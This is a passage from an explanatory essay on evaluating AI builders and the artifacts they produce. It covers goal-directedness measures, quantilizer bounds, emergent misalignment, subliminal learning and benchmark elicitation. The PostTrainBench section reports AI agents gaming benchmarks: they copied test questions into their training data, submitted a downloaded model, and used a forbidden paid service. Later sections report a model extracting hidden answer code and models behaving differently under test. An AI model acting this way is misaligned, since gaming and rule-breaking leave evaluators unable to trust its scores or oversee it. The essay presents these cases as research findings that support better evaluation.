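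That experiment used only the raw weights of small networks trained on two artificial tasks. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success by reading a model's activations as it worked. They gave the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct lists of small programming jobs and found 122 attention heads whose output indicated which job the model would do next. Three tokens before the model began writing the code for a job, a readout from these heads described the job correctly over 90% of the time, according to an AI judge that gave credit for partial matches. When they copied the heads' output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually wrote code for the copied job in C++, so the heads had encoded the job separately from the programming language.

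The model does not seem to store this sub-goal as it works. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it repeatedly rereads the instructions, compares them with the code written so far and works out what remains. They support this by showing that they could redirect the model halfway through a job by changing what the heads read from the instructions. These results are good evidence that a language model can represent a goal internally. However, these results don't answer the argument about the mouse, because the experimenters had specified the jobs in the prompt and knew what to look for.

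The best reply to that argument is that the measure is relative but not arbitrary. Speed is relative too, but two people who agree on a reference point will measure the same speed. Similarly, once an evaluator has stated the decisions, the targets, the class of utility functions and the environment, anybody can recalculate MEG and get the same number, apart from errors in the search for the best utility function. Optimization power in bits is also relative, since it depends on a default distribution.

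An evaluator can also distinguish between possible goals by creating situations where they conflict. If agent C might be minimizing either overtime or late deliveries, the evaluator can simulate days on which reducing one increases the other. This won't rule out every other possible goal, but a regulator rarely needs to know whether C is minimizing overtime for this year or forever, unless the difference would change C's behavior in ways that matter. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say they are "amenable" to using the measures as practical tools, as long as people state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

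### Directed but weak, strong but undirected

A system can be highly goal-directed and still have little power. Suppose a thermostat decides every minute whether to switch on the heater, and always makes the choice that brings the room closer to 20 °C. Its MEG for temperature is one bit per decision, the maximum for a choice between two options. But if someone opens a window and the heater can't keep up, the thermostat can only leave the heater on, because it has no way to close the window or call a repairer.

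The other measures give different results for the thermostat. It is a borderline case under Orseau and colleagues' measure, because "switch on the heater when it's cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near 20 °C" and predicts the same behaviour. MEG compares the goal only with a uniform guess, so its result doesn't depend on whether a simple rule predicts the behaviour just as well. Under the causal test, the thermostat is not an agent unless its designers count as part of it. A rule that restricts "goal-directed systems" would therefore have to specify which measure to use.

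Program B is a much stronger optimizer, but its goal doesn't extend beyond the current query. The hypothesis that B is optimizing for low overtime predicts very well which schedule it will return for today's orders. The hypothesis that B is optimizing for the firm's continued use of it predicts nothing, because B can't influence that decision, so its MEG for that goal is zero. Even if a programmer gave B access to the order book, it would not delete difficult orders to make tomorrow easier, because its search considers only schedules. Agent C could influence the firm's decision and delete orders, so an evaluator would have to test whether it does either. A strong solver can also lack any visible search, like the networks that look ahead inside their weights, and still only answer the question.

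Low goal-directedness doesn't justify exempting a strong solver from a limit, because somebody can supply the missing goal. The PushBench results show that control code can make an agent much more persistent without making its model any more capable. If C can call B as a tool, the pair combines C's pursuit of a goal across days with B's ability to find excellent schedules. Testing B and C separately would not measure what they can do together.

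## Why can a well-rated process produce a dangerous artifact?

All the measures described above come from running or examining the artifact. Many people would find it more natural to judge the builder by how it works, as a manager judges an engineer by reading the code and asking about the decisions behind it. This is a *process evaluation*, whereas an *artifact evaluation* tests what the finished product does when it runs. A builder can do very well in a process evaluation and still deliver a product that fails an artifact evaluation.

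### What process evaluations score

Suppose a reviewer watches the builder write program B, the warehouse scheduler. The reviewer might check whether the steps were sound, such as whether the builder looked at the overtime records before writing a formula to predict overtime. The reviewer might also check the code for bugs, security holes and parts that nobody can follow, or use a rubric for research quality to give points for a fair baseline and an honest account of failed experiments. The reviewer could also ask how closely the builder behaved like a competent human engineer.

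B could get full marks on all of these, since it is an ordinary tree search. If the builder changed one number in the settings file so that the program examined a trillion schedules instead of a thousand, the steps would be just as sound and the code just as clean. But even if the program only picked schedules at random and kept the best, its optimization power would rise from about 10 bits to about 40.

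A careful reviewer might notice the number, but to know whether it matters, they would have to work out what the program will do with a trillion schedules, which is a question about the artifact.

### Simple procedures that made strong optimizers

Natural selection would score poorly on research quality. Organisms copy themselves with small errors, and the ones whose errors help them reproduce leave more copies. This process involves no planning, yet it produced human brains, which plan decades ahead and often pursue goals that have little to do with reproduction.

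Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, is also simple. It repeats one update:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

w is the list of weights, L is the loss, ∇L(w) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the learning rate. Each update moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The same rule can train one network to read handwritten digits and another to play chess by looking several moves ahead, so a reviewer who rated only the rule would have to give both training runs the same rating.

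Both procedures used enormous resources to produce their strongest optimizers, so a process evaluation that recorded resources would have given some warning. That is a good reason to record them. But a builder can avoid repeating that work by downloading a trained network with one line of code.

Arbital notes that a sufficiently intelligent person may eventually get lazy and build an AI to do their work, because that is easier and takes only limited effort. An AI could do the same, so the builder's effort is a poor guide to how hard the artifact optimizes.

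### The quantilizer bound

Unlike the other standards, closeness to normal human behaviour comes with a mathematical guarantee if the builder is a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution of actions.

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to q. It then scales these probabilities up so that they add up to 1, which means dividing each of them by q:

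Q(a) = D(a)/q if the quantilizer keeps a, and 0 if it doesn't

An action on the boundary may get only part of its share. No action can get more than D(a)/q, a result that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states and proves as a lemma. Adding up all the actions that lead to some event E gives

Q(E) ≤ D(E)/q

With q = 0.01, no event can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the choice carries at most about 6.6 bits of selection (log₂ 100). If human engineers would take some reckless action once in 10,000 jobs, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 100.

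The same limit applies to average harm. If the engineers' actions cause an average of $50 of damage per job, the quantilizer's cause at most $5,000. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that quantilization is optimal among strategies that keep average harm within this limit. This is because no such strategy can give an action a probability above D(a)/q, and a quantilizer gives the highest-ranked actions that maximum until the probability runs out.

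#### When the action launches a search

Suppose the reckless action is to launch a program that draws 2⁴⁰ schedules at random and keeps the best. At a millisecond per schedule, 10,000 processors can finish the job in about 31 hours. A random schedule would be as good as the winning one only about once in 2⁴⁰ draws, so the artifact exerts about 40 bits of optimization.

| | Builder's choice | Artifact's search |
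|---|---|---|
| Possible outcomes | Actions the builder could take | Schedules for the warehouse |
| Default distribution | What human engineers would do | Schedules drawn at random |
| Bits | At most 6.6 | About 40 |

The two figures are compatible because they refer to different outcome spaces. For the same reason, subtracting one from the other is meaningless, and 6.6 bits doesn't limit the artifact's optimization power. Choosing one button out of a hundred takes 6.6 bits of selection, whatever the button does.

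The quantilizer bound does limit how *often* the builder launches the search, here to a probability of at most 1% per job. The probability may well be the full 1%, because launching the search leads to an excellent schedule and so probably ranks near the top. Over 100 independent jobs, the chance of at least one launch could then be as high as 63%.

The limit also rules out nothing if the action is common enough. If one engineer in 50 would launch such a search, the limit is D(E)/q = 0.02/0.01 = 2, or 200%. This could easily happen with a builder whose job is to write scheduling software.

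The harm version of the bound covers damage that the artifact does later, if the evaluator counts that damage as harm caused by the action that created the artifact. But to use the bound, the evaluator must know the average damage caused by the artifacts that human engineers would build. That average could be large if a few of those artifacts are very dangerous.

#### Many normal steps

The bound applies to a single choice, but a builder makes many. Suppose it writes a program in 40 steps, and at each step picks at random from the better half of what human engineers would do (q = 0.5). This makes each step at most twice as likely as under the base distribution. These factors multiply across steps, so a particular 40-step program can become up to 2⁴⁰ times as likely as it would be if engineers wrote it.

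A reviewer scoring the steps one at a time would see 40 normal choices, each slightly better than average. MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and this multiplication across steps is one reason to expect trouble. The builder could avoid the multiplication by quantilizing over whole programs instead of steps. With q = 0.01, the factor of 100 would then apply to the finished program, though that program could still be a powerful search.

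#### Quantilizers in practice

Carey studied when a quantilizer is the safest choice for an agent whose score leaves out part of what its designers want. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the missing part can do unlimited harm but only limited good. If the harm is limited and the good is not, either imitating people or maximizing the score gives a better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation gives any guarantee.

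Carey then tried quantilizers in three simulated games with faulty scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward, so the agent that maximized the score leaned over and fell. The quantilizers learned from the top-scoring human attempts instead and did better than the maximizer in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

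These results suggest that staying close to human behaviour can prevent some of the strange tricks that maximizers find. However, the agents in these games could only drive a car, hop or play pinball, so none of them could do damage by building something else.

### Emergent misalignment

When the artifact is a trained model, it can acquire properties that a reader of its training data would not expect, even though the data looks easy to inspect.

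One example is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) recounts how Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. Asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money, or called for the eradication of humanity. A code reviewer could have found the security holes in the training data and predicted that the model would write insecure code, but it would have been much harder to predict its answers on unrelated subjects.

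Domingues and colleagues wanted a more reliable way to measure the effect. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause it, then tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each dataset, they removed the test items on the same subject as the training data, because one would expect a model trained on bad medical advice to give more of it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers.

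They measured how far each kind of bad behaviour moved towards its worst possible rate:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives people in 20% of its answers before training and 60% after, its shift is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The table gives each model's average shift over the behaviours and datasets, and the change in its average score on three ability tests (science questions, school arithmetic and following instructions).

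| Model | Average shift in bad behaviour | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

The control models barely shifted, so the bad answers in the training data caused most of the change, not the prompts or the act of fine-tuning. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, and AI judges scored the answers, so small differences between models may not mean much. But the gap between 0.565 and 0.001 is very large, and the datasets were the same, so nobody could have known from the data alone which of these models would change.

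Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B may have resisted because of its unusual design. Their fine-tuning method adjusted the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the starting model matters. A model's internal activations on the test questions before narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

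The size of the effect also varies between datasets and tests. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Across the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, training on insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that researchers usually ask, but their larger test still detected a shift of 0.18 towards discrimination.

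These experiments concern a model's traits, not its power. Starting to give cruel advice doesn't make a model better at scheduling trucks, and six of the eight models changed by less than two points on the ability tests. The other two became less capable, which may explain part of Ministral's large shift. The experiments therefore show that the data can be a poor guide to a model's traits, but not that an inspector would overlook a stronger optimizer.

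### Subliminal learning

The datasets that cause emergent misalignment often contain something visibly wrong, such as a security hole or bad advice, but the data in *subliminal learning* can look harmless. A "teacher" model with some trait generates data about an unrelated subject, and a "student" model trained on that data acquires the trait.

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, and a team at the University of Zurich, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated part of the work. Their procedure had four steps:

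1. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, actor or politician.
2. They had the teacher continue 30,000 lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't a properly formatted list and kept 10,000 of the rest.
3. They fine-tuned a student on these lists, starting from the same model as the teacher but without the instruction. A control student learned from lists written by a model that had never received the instruction.
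4. They asked both students about their favourites, without mentioning the trait.

The training data consisted only of numbers. When the model was Qwen2.5-7B and the teacher's favourite was Donald Trump, the control student named Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the other student named him in about 78%.

Van der Weijden and colleagues also checked whether a simple classifier could tell a panda-loving teacher's lists of numbers from ordinary ones. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a random list from the panda teacher as more panda-like than a random control list, was 0.53, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With thousands of lists and a matching control set, an inspector might detect a difference, but that would not reveal that the difference involved pandas.

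The effect varied by trait, task and model. It was stronger for politicians than for animals, and weaker when the teacher continued chess openings instead of lists of numbers. Qwen students became *less* likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers biased toward those animals. Ministral-8B showed almost no effect with any trait or task.

#### How fragile is the effect?

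The strongest criticism is *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), where "artifact" means a by-product of the method. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and learning a small correction to them. A number called the *rank* limits how complex the correction can be. Nief and colleagues found that traits passed to the student most strongly at intermediate ranks. The effect was weak or absent at very low or high ranks, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

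The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. In one experiment, the teacher model favored wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. Before training, the rate was 8.9%. When the training prompt instead identified the model as ChatGPT, the rate was 97.9% under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's usual one.

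This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but it doesn't make the data easier to inspect. An inspector would need to know the training method and the prompts as well as the data. AI builders also often use LoRA. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA in nearly all of its PostTrainBench tasks, although Gemini 3.1 Pro trained all the weights in about two-thirds of its tasks.

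Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which studies how these traits pass through successive models, lists several proposed explanations. One is that raising the probability of one token also raises the probability of unrelated tokens. Another is that the student learns from the few tokens where the teacher's choice differs from its own.

Like emergent misalignment, subliminal learning is about traits. A student that names Trump in most of its answers has not become a better planner, and the subliminal learning experiments didn't test whether a teacher could pass on an *ability* through harmless-looking data.

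### What audits of the process can reveal

Process evaluations can also catch problems that artifact evaluations miss. PostTrainBench provides good examples because it tests the finished model and also uses an AI judge to read the agent's code, training scripts and data.

When Rank and colleagues extended their evaluation to more agents, the judge flagged 23 cases of contamination, meaning that material from the test had ended up in the training data. Five agents were responsible. The agents generally knew that the rules forbade this, and their methods ranged from crude to careful:

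- MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the GPQA science test and repeated them ten times. A comment in its code stated that the purpose was to overfit to the test.
- Claude Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval programming problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the names of the functions, leaving the rest unchanged.
- Kimi K2.5 read the files used to grade health advice, then wrote training examples to match the topics and marking criteria.

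A model that has memorized GPQA's questions can get a high GPQA score without knowing more science, so the score overstates what the artifact can do. Reading the training script reveals this mistake immediately, whereas retesting the artifact on the same questions won't.

Kimi K2.5 also broke the rules in another way. After several failed attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B, it submitted the model's official instruction-tuned version, which anyone can download, and disclosed this in its script's notes. The score would have been accurate for the artifact but misleading about the builder, which had contributed nothing. A rule that limits artifacts should still apply to a borrowed model, since it is as powerful as it would be if the agent had trained it.

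Some violations leave no clear trace in the artifact. In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote after about two and a half hours that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's paid service to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts, it used the service anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text available to the agent. Testing the finished model would be unlikely to reveal where its training data came from.

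Opus 4.6 had the highest average score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for a general pattern is thin, though, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

The audits were also easier in some cases because the agents described what they were doing in comments. Opus 4.6 had labelled some of its training examples as exact copies of test samples. An agent that wrote misleading comments, or none, would have been harder to catch. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may produce both false positives and false negatives, and they expect this kind of cheating to become harder to detect as agents improve.

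### Supervising the builder's steps

Defenders of *process supervision* make a different argument, about how developers train the builder. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a builder may get its reward at the end of a long task, based on the result. Training then strengthens all the steps that led to a good result, including steps whose purpose nobody understood. Under process supervision, a reviewer instead rewards each step for seeming sensible at the time, regardless of later results.

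Suppose developers reward agent C at the end of each quarter for low overtime. C might learn to delete difficult orders in the first week, because this reduces overtime in the following months. Under process supervision, a reviewer rewards each step instead. C is then rewarded for deleting an order only if the reviewer approves, and the later fall in overtime adds nothing. This limits long-range optimization in the builder, because C has much less reason to learn long plans that the reviewer doesn't understand.

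This is a good reason to supervise builders step by step, although a builder could still learn to make bad steps look sensible. It also makes some dangerous artifacts less likely, because a builder that doesn't plan months ahead is less likely to deliberately create an accomplice. But it does not limit the power of an artifact that the reviewer approves. "Write a tree search and let it run over the weekend" is a sensible step in a scheduling project, and a builder can propose it without a long-range plan.

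Whether the reviewer *should* approve that step depends on how strong the search will be. The reviewer could require the builder to run the program in a simulated warehouse first, and forbid its use if the program scores too high. Evaluating the artifact would then be part of the process, and the reviewer's decision would be only as reliable as that test.

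## How far can tests of the artifact be trusted?

Suppose a reviewer runs program B in a simulated warehouse and it cuts overtime by 20 hours. This shows that B can cut overtime by at least that much there. But a limit on strong optimizers requires showing that B *cannot* cut it by more than some amount. To prove that, the reviewer would have to rule out every way of running B, including ways that use tools and instructions nobody has written yet.

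ability of an artifact = the maximum of its score over all setups

A *setup* means the harness, prompts, tools, computing budget and any extra tuning. A test measures the artifact's score in one setup, which can't exceed its maximum score across all setups. The result is therefore a *lower bound* on the artifact's ability, but a safety limit needs an *upper bound*. Evaluators call the work of bringing the measured score closer to the maximum *elicitation*.

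Even the lower bound applies only to the kind of task in the test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models attempted real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two of them lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. These failures don't provide an upper bound, because some of the attempts might have succeeded with a different setup.

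### The same model in two harnesses

PostTrainBench, in which agents train small language models, shows how much the setup can matter. Rank and colleagues ran each of three models in its developer's own harness and in OpenCode, an open-source harness that supports models from many companies.

| Model | Developer's harness | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 14.9% |
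| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% | 17.3% |

The small models score 7.5% before any training. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.1 Codex Max only in OpenCode would have concluded that it could hardly train models at all, but in OpenAI's harness it closed 28% of the gap between the untrained models and the official ones.

The figures for the developers' harnesses are averages of three runs, and those for OpenCode come from one run each. The 12-point difference for GPT-5.1 Codex Max is nearly five times the standard deviation of its three runs, so it is probably not due to chance. Gemini's 3.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. Opus 4.5 did equally well in both harnesses, so an evaluator can't correct for a poor harness by adding a fixed number of points.

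A single setting can matter too. In the same harness, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 13.8% at medium reasoning effort and 17.8% at high effort.

### Abilities that arrive after the test

Developers keep finding ways to get more out of models that have already finished their main training. These improvements are hard to compare, because ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a reading test may represent very different gains. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into one unit, the *compute-equivalent gain* (CEG). The calculation has four steps:

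1. Measure the performance of a model trained as efficiently as possible with an amount of computation C.
2. Add the improvement, such as a calculator, and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation a model would need to reach the second result *without* the improvement.
4. Divide: CEG = C′/C.

For example, suppose a model scores 50% on an arithmetic test and a calculator raises this to 60%. If a model without a calculator would need five times as much training to reach 60%, the CEG is 5.

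Davidson and colleagues calculated most of their figures from other researchers' published experiments. One of these experiments tested Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers had tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Toolformer beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation, so the CEG on those tests was more than 20.

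| Improvement | CEG | Tuning cost (share of original training) | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent harness | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

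Most of the improvements in the survey had a CEG above 5. Tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, which means many people who could not afford to train such a model could afford to improve one. This is a problem for any limit based on training computation, because a model just under the limit could perform, on some tasks, like one trained with 20 times as much.

These figures are rough, and Davidson and colleagues were not highly confident in the individual estimates. A CEG also applies only to the test used to calculate it. A calculator that raises arithmetic scores as much as a fivefold increase in training would may not help at all in a negotiation, whereas more training usually helps with both.

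The figures are also out of date, since step-by-step reasoning and tools are now standard. But newer harnesses still improve performance a lot, as they did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

An artifact can also do more after a test because somebody gives it more computation, data or access. The last row of the table is an example of extra computation. As an example of extra data, Davidson and colleagues describe a model that looks up passages similar to the text it is predicting. On one dataset its CEG was over 43, although each use took at most 10% more computation. New access can let an artifact do more even if its skills don't improve. If the evaluator tested agent C without an email account, the test didn't measure how well C bargains with hauliers, and a manager could connect an account the next day.

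### When the test runs out of hard tasks

A test can give something close to an upper bound if it includes tasks that the artifact fails even after serious elicitation. Evaluators are finding it harder to write such tasks for the best models. This difficulty is clearest with the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the answer. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

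P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

A system with a two-hour horizon may still complete longer tasks. GPT-5, an older model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a rule that treated the horizon as the artifact's limit would underestimate what it can do on the kinds of task it does well, and in its more successful attempts at other tasks.

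According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the curve doesn't fall to 50% anywhere in the data, and very different values of h fit about equally well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it, so the uncertainty is greatest in the direction that matters for safety. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

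In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the range from 5.3 to 66 hours represents about 13 months of progress.

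Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and cost easily more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would go from 32 hours to 64 in that time, so even 64-hour tasks would not stay hard for long.

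Work without checkable answers is even harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to the article. Tasks like these can still measure ability beyond that of the best models, which makes them valuable for an upper bound. But experts have to read each answer, and they may disagree.

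Doubling an AI's time horizon does not always take the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A regulator who assumed that every doubling is equally hard could misjudge how close an artifact is to a limit.

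#### Cheating on the test

A high score can also come from cheating, in which case it isn't even a lower bound. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and counted these attempts.

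Suppose an artifact solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Counting the cheating as success gives 70%, which credits the artifact with solutions it didn't find. Counting it as failure gives 50%, but the artifact might have solved some of those 20 tasks if cheating had been impossible. The best remedy is to fix the loophole and run those tasks again. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so its score may not reflect what it does in ordinary use.

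### What reading the code can settle

If no set of tests can cover every setup, an evaluator can't in general get an upper bound from the artifact's code either. The reason is Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It applies to properties of what a program computes, not how it is written. No procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

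Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it will ever print a schedule with less than ten hours of overtime for a certain day. Take any program P and write a new one that runs P, ignores P's output, and then prints a schedule with nine hours of overtime for that day. The new program prints that schedule only if P eventually stops. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program ever stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

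The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still prove properties of particular programs, especially if the rules restrict the form of those programs. Rule list A has no loops, so it always stops. Suppose it picks a truck's dock from the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the truck is late. There are 2³⁰ possible sets of answers, or about 1.07 billion. A computer that checks a million a second can go through all of them in 18 minutes and confirm, for example, that A never sends frozen food to an unrefrigerated dock. Extra computing time also can't make A stronger, because it doesn't change the schedule A produces.

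An inspector learns less from reading B's code. They can confirm that B only outputs schedules and stops after examining a million of them, but these facts don't determine how good the best schedule will be. A million blind draws would give about 20 bits of optimization. B abandons unpromising branches early, so it might do as well as a billion blind draws, or a trillion, depending on the day's orders. The inspector usually has to run B to find out how well it does.

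Sometimes the problem puts an upper bound on performance even when the code doesn't provide one. If the day's trucks need 500 hours of loading and the crews' normal shifts add up to 480, no schedule can have less than 20 hours of overtime. This bound holds for any scheduler that can't change the orders or the shifts. It applies to B, which can't change either, but not to agent C, which can postpone a delivery.

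C's harness is ordinary code, so an inspector can read it to see which tools C has and which accounts it can use. If C has no access to the payment system, it can't pay anyone directly. But how C uses its tools depends on its weights, which nobody can yet read the way people read code. If one of the tools runs code, C can also write and run programs that the inspector has never seen, including a copy of B.

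### Working towards an upper bound

An evaluator can still make a test much more informative by varying the computing budget and plotting the score at each level, as with the slope for test-time computation. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test hasn't reached the artifact's limit, and the evaluator should report that along with the score.

Evaluators can also tune the artifact for the task as hard as a determined user would. METR first tries different harnesses on a small set of development tasks and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. It then runs the chosen setup on a separate set of test tasks, so that the tuning doesn't overfit to the test tasks. Afterwards it checks whether the agent had enough tokens, and people review any runs that look like cheating. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

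Evaluators can often afford a second harness. For Rank and colleagues, one full set of 28 PostTrainBench jobs cost up to about $840 in GPU time, plus anywhere from $35 or less to $910 for the agent. That is worth spending to avoid mistaking a score of 19.7% for one of 7.7%. An evaluator could also fine-tune the artifact on similar tasks, since users with access to its weights could do the same.

Evaluators should report the trend as well as the latest score, because some errors affect every measurement in the same way and largely cancel out in the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons were much less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the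 typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

That trend compares successive models, so an evaluator can't use it to predict how much one artifact will improve after delivery. That prediction requires scores for the same model in older and newer harnesses, or before and after tuning.

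Finally, the evaluator can add a margin. Davidson and colleagues call this a "safety buffer", and suggest starting protective measures below the level of capability considered dangerous. Suppose a rule forbids artifacts with a time horizon above 40 hours, and C's measured horizon is 10 hours. If the human times could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, C's true horizon might be 23 hours. If a better harness could double that, it might be 46 hours, so C would fail. With this margin, an artifact would pass only if its measured horizon were below 40/(2.3 × 2), or about 8.7 hours.

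The factor of two for a better harness is an assumption, and no single factor suits every task. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, training a model on examples of people following instructions, and then on human preferences, had a CEG above 3,900 for following instructions but didn't help on many other language tests. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the margin separately for each ability that the rule covers, and test again when somebody gives the artifact a harness or tool that the first test didn't include.

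## Which system should the artifact be compared with?

A 40-hour limit on time horizon compares the artifact with a fixed number. A rule against "stronger" optimizers could instead compare the artifact with the AI that built it, the best existing system, skilled people, or the recent pace of progress, and this choice largely determines what the rule bans.

| The artifact may not exceed | What this permits | What this forbids |
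|---|---|---|
| Its builder | Any number of artifacts as strong as the builder | A harmless solver that beats the builder at one task |
| The best system available | Catching up with the leader | Any advance on the leader, however safe |
| Skilled humans | Millions of cheap artifacts slightly below human level | Chess engines and route planners, if applied task by task |
| A fixed threshold | Anything below the line, however fast developers approach it | Anything above it, even once such systems are ordinary |
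| The past trend | Any level of ability, if developers reach it slowly enough | A sudden jump, even between two weak systems |

### The builder

Comparing the artifact with its builder fits the worry that AI systems will build successors more powerful than themselves, but a rule that applied this comparison task by task would ban most useful software. People usually write a program to do something they can't do as well themselves. The builder here is usually a language model, which would schedule trucks badly if it couldn't run any code, so Program B would easily beat it.

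An evaluator could let the builder use tools, but then the rule bans almost nothing, because the builder can write B during the test and run it. A workable version needs a budget, such as ten minutes per warehouse day for each side. The builder then has to write and debug a scheduler in that time, while B can spend all ten minutes searching.

Under the rule, a builder may also make a thousand agents as strong as itself, and each of those may make a thousand more. Together they can do far more than the original builder, although no single agent exceeds it.

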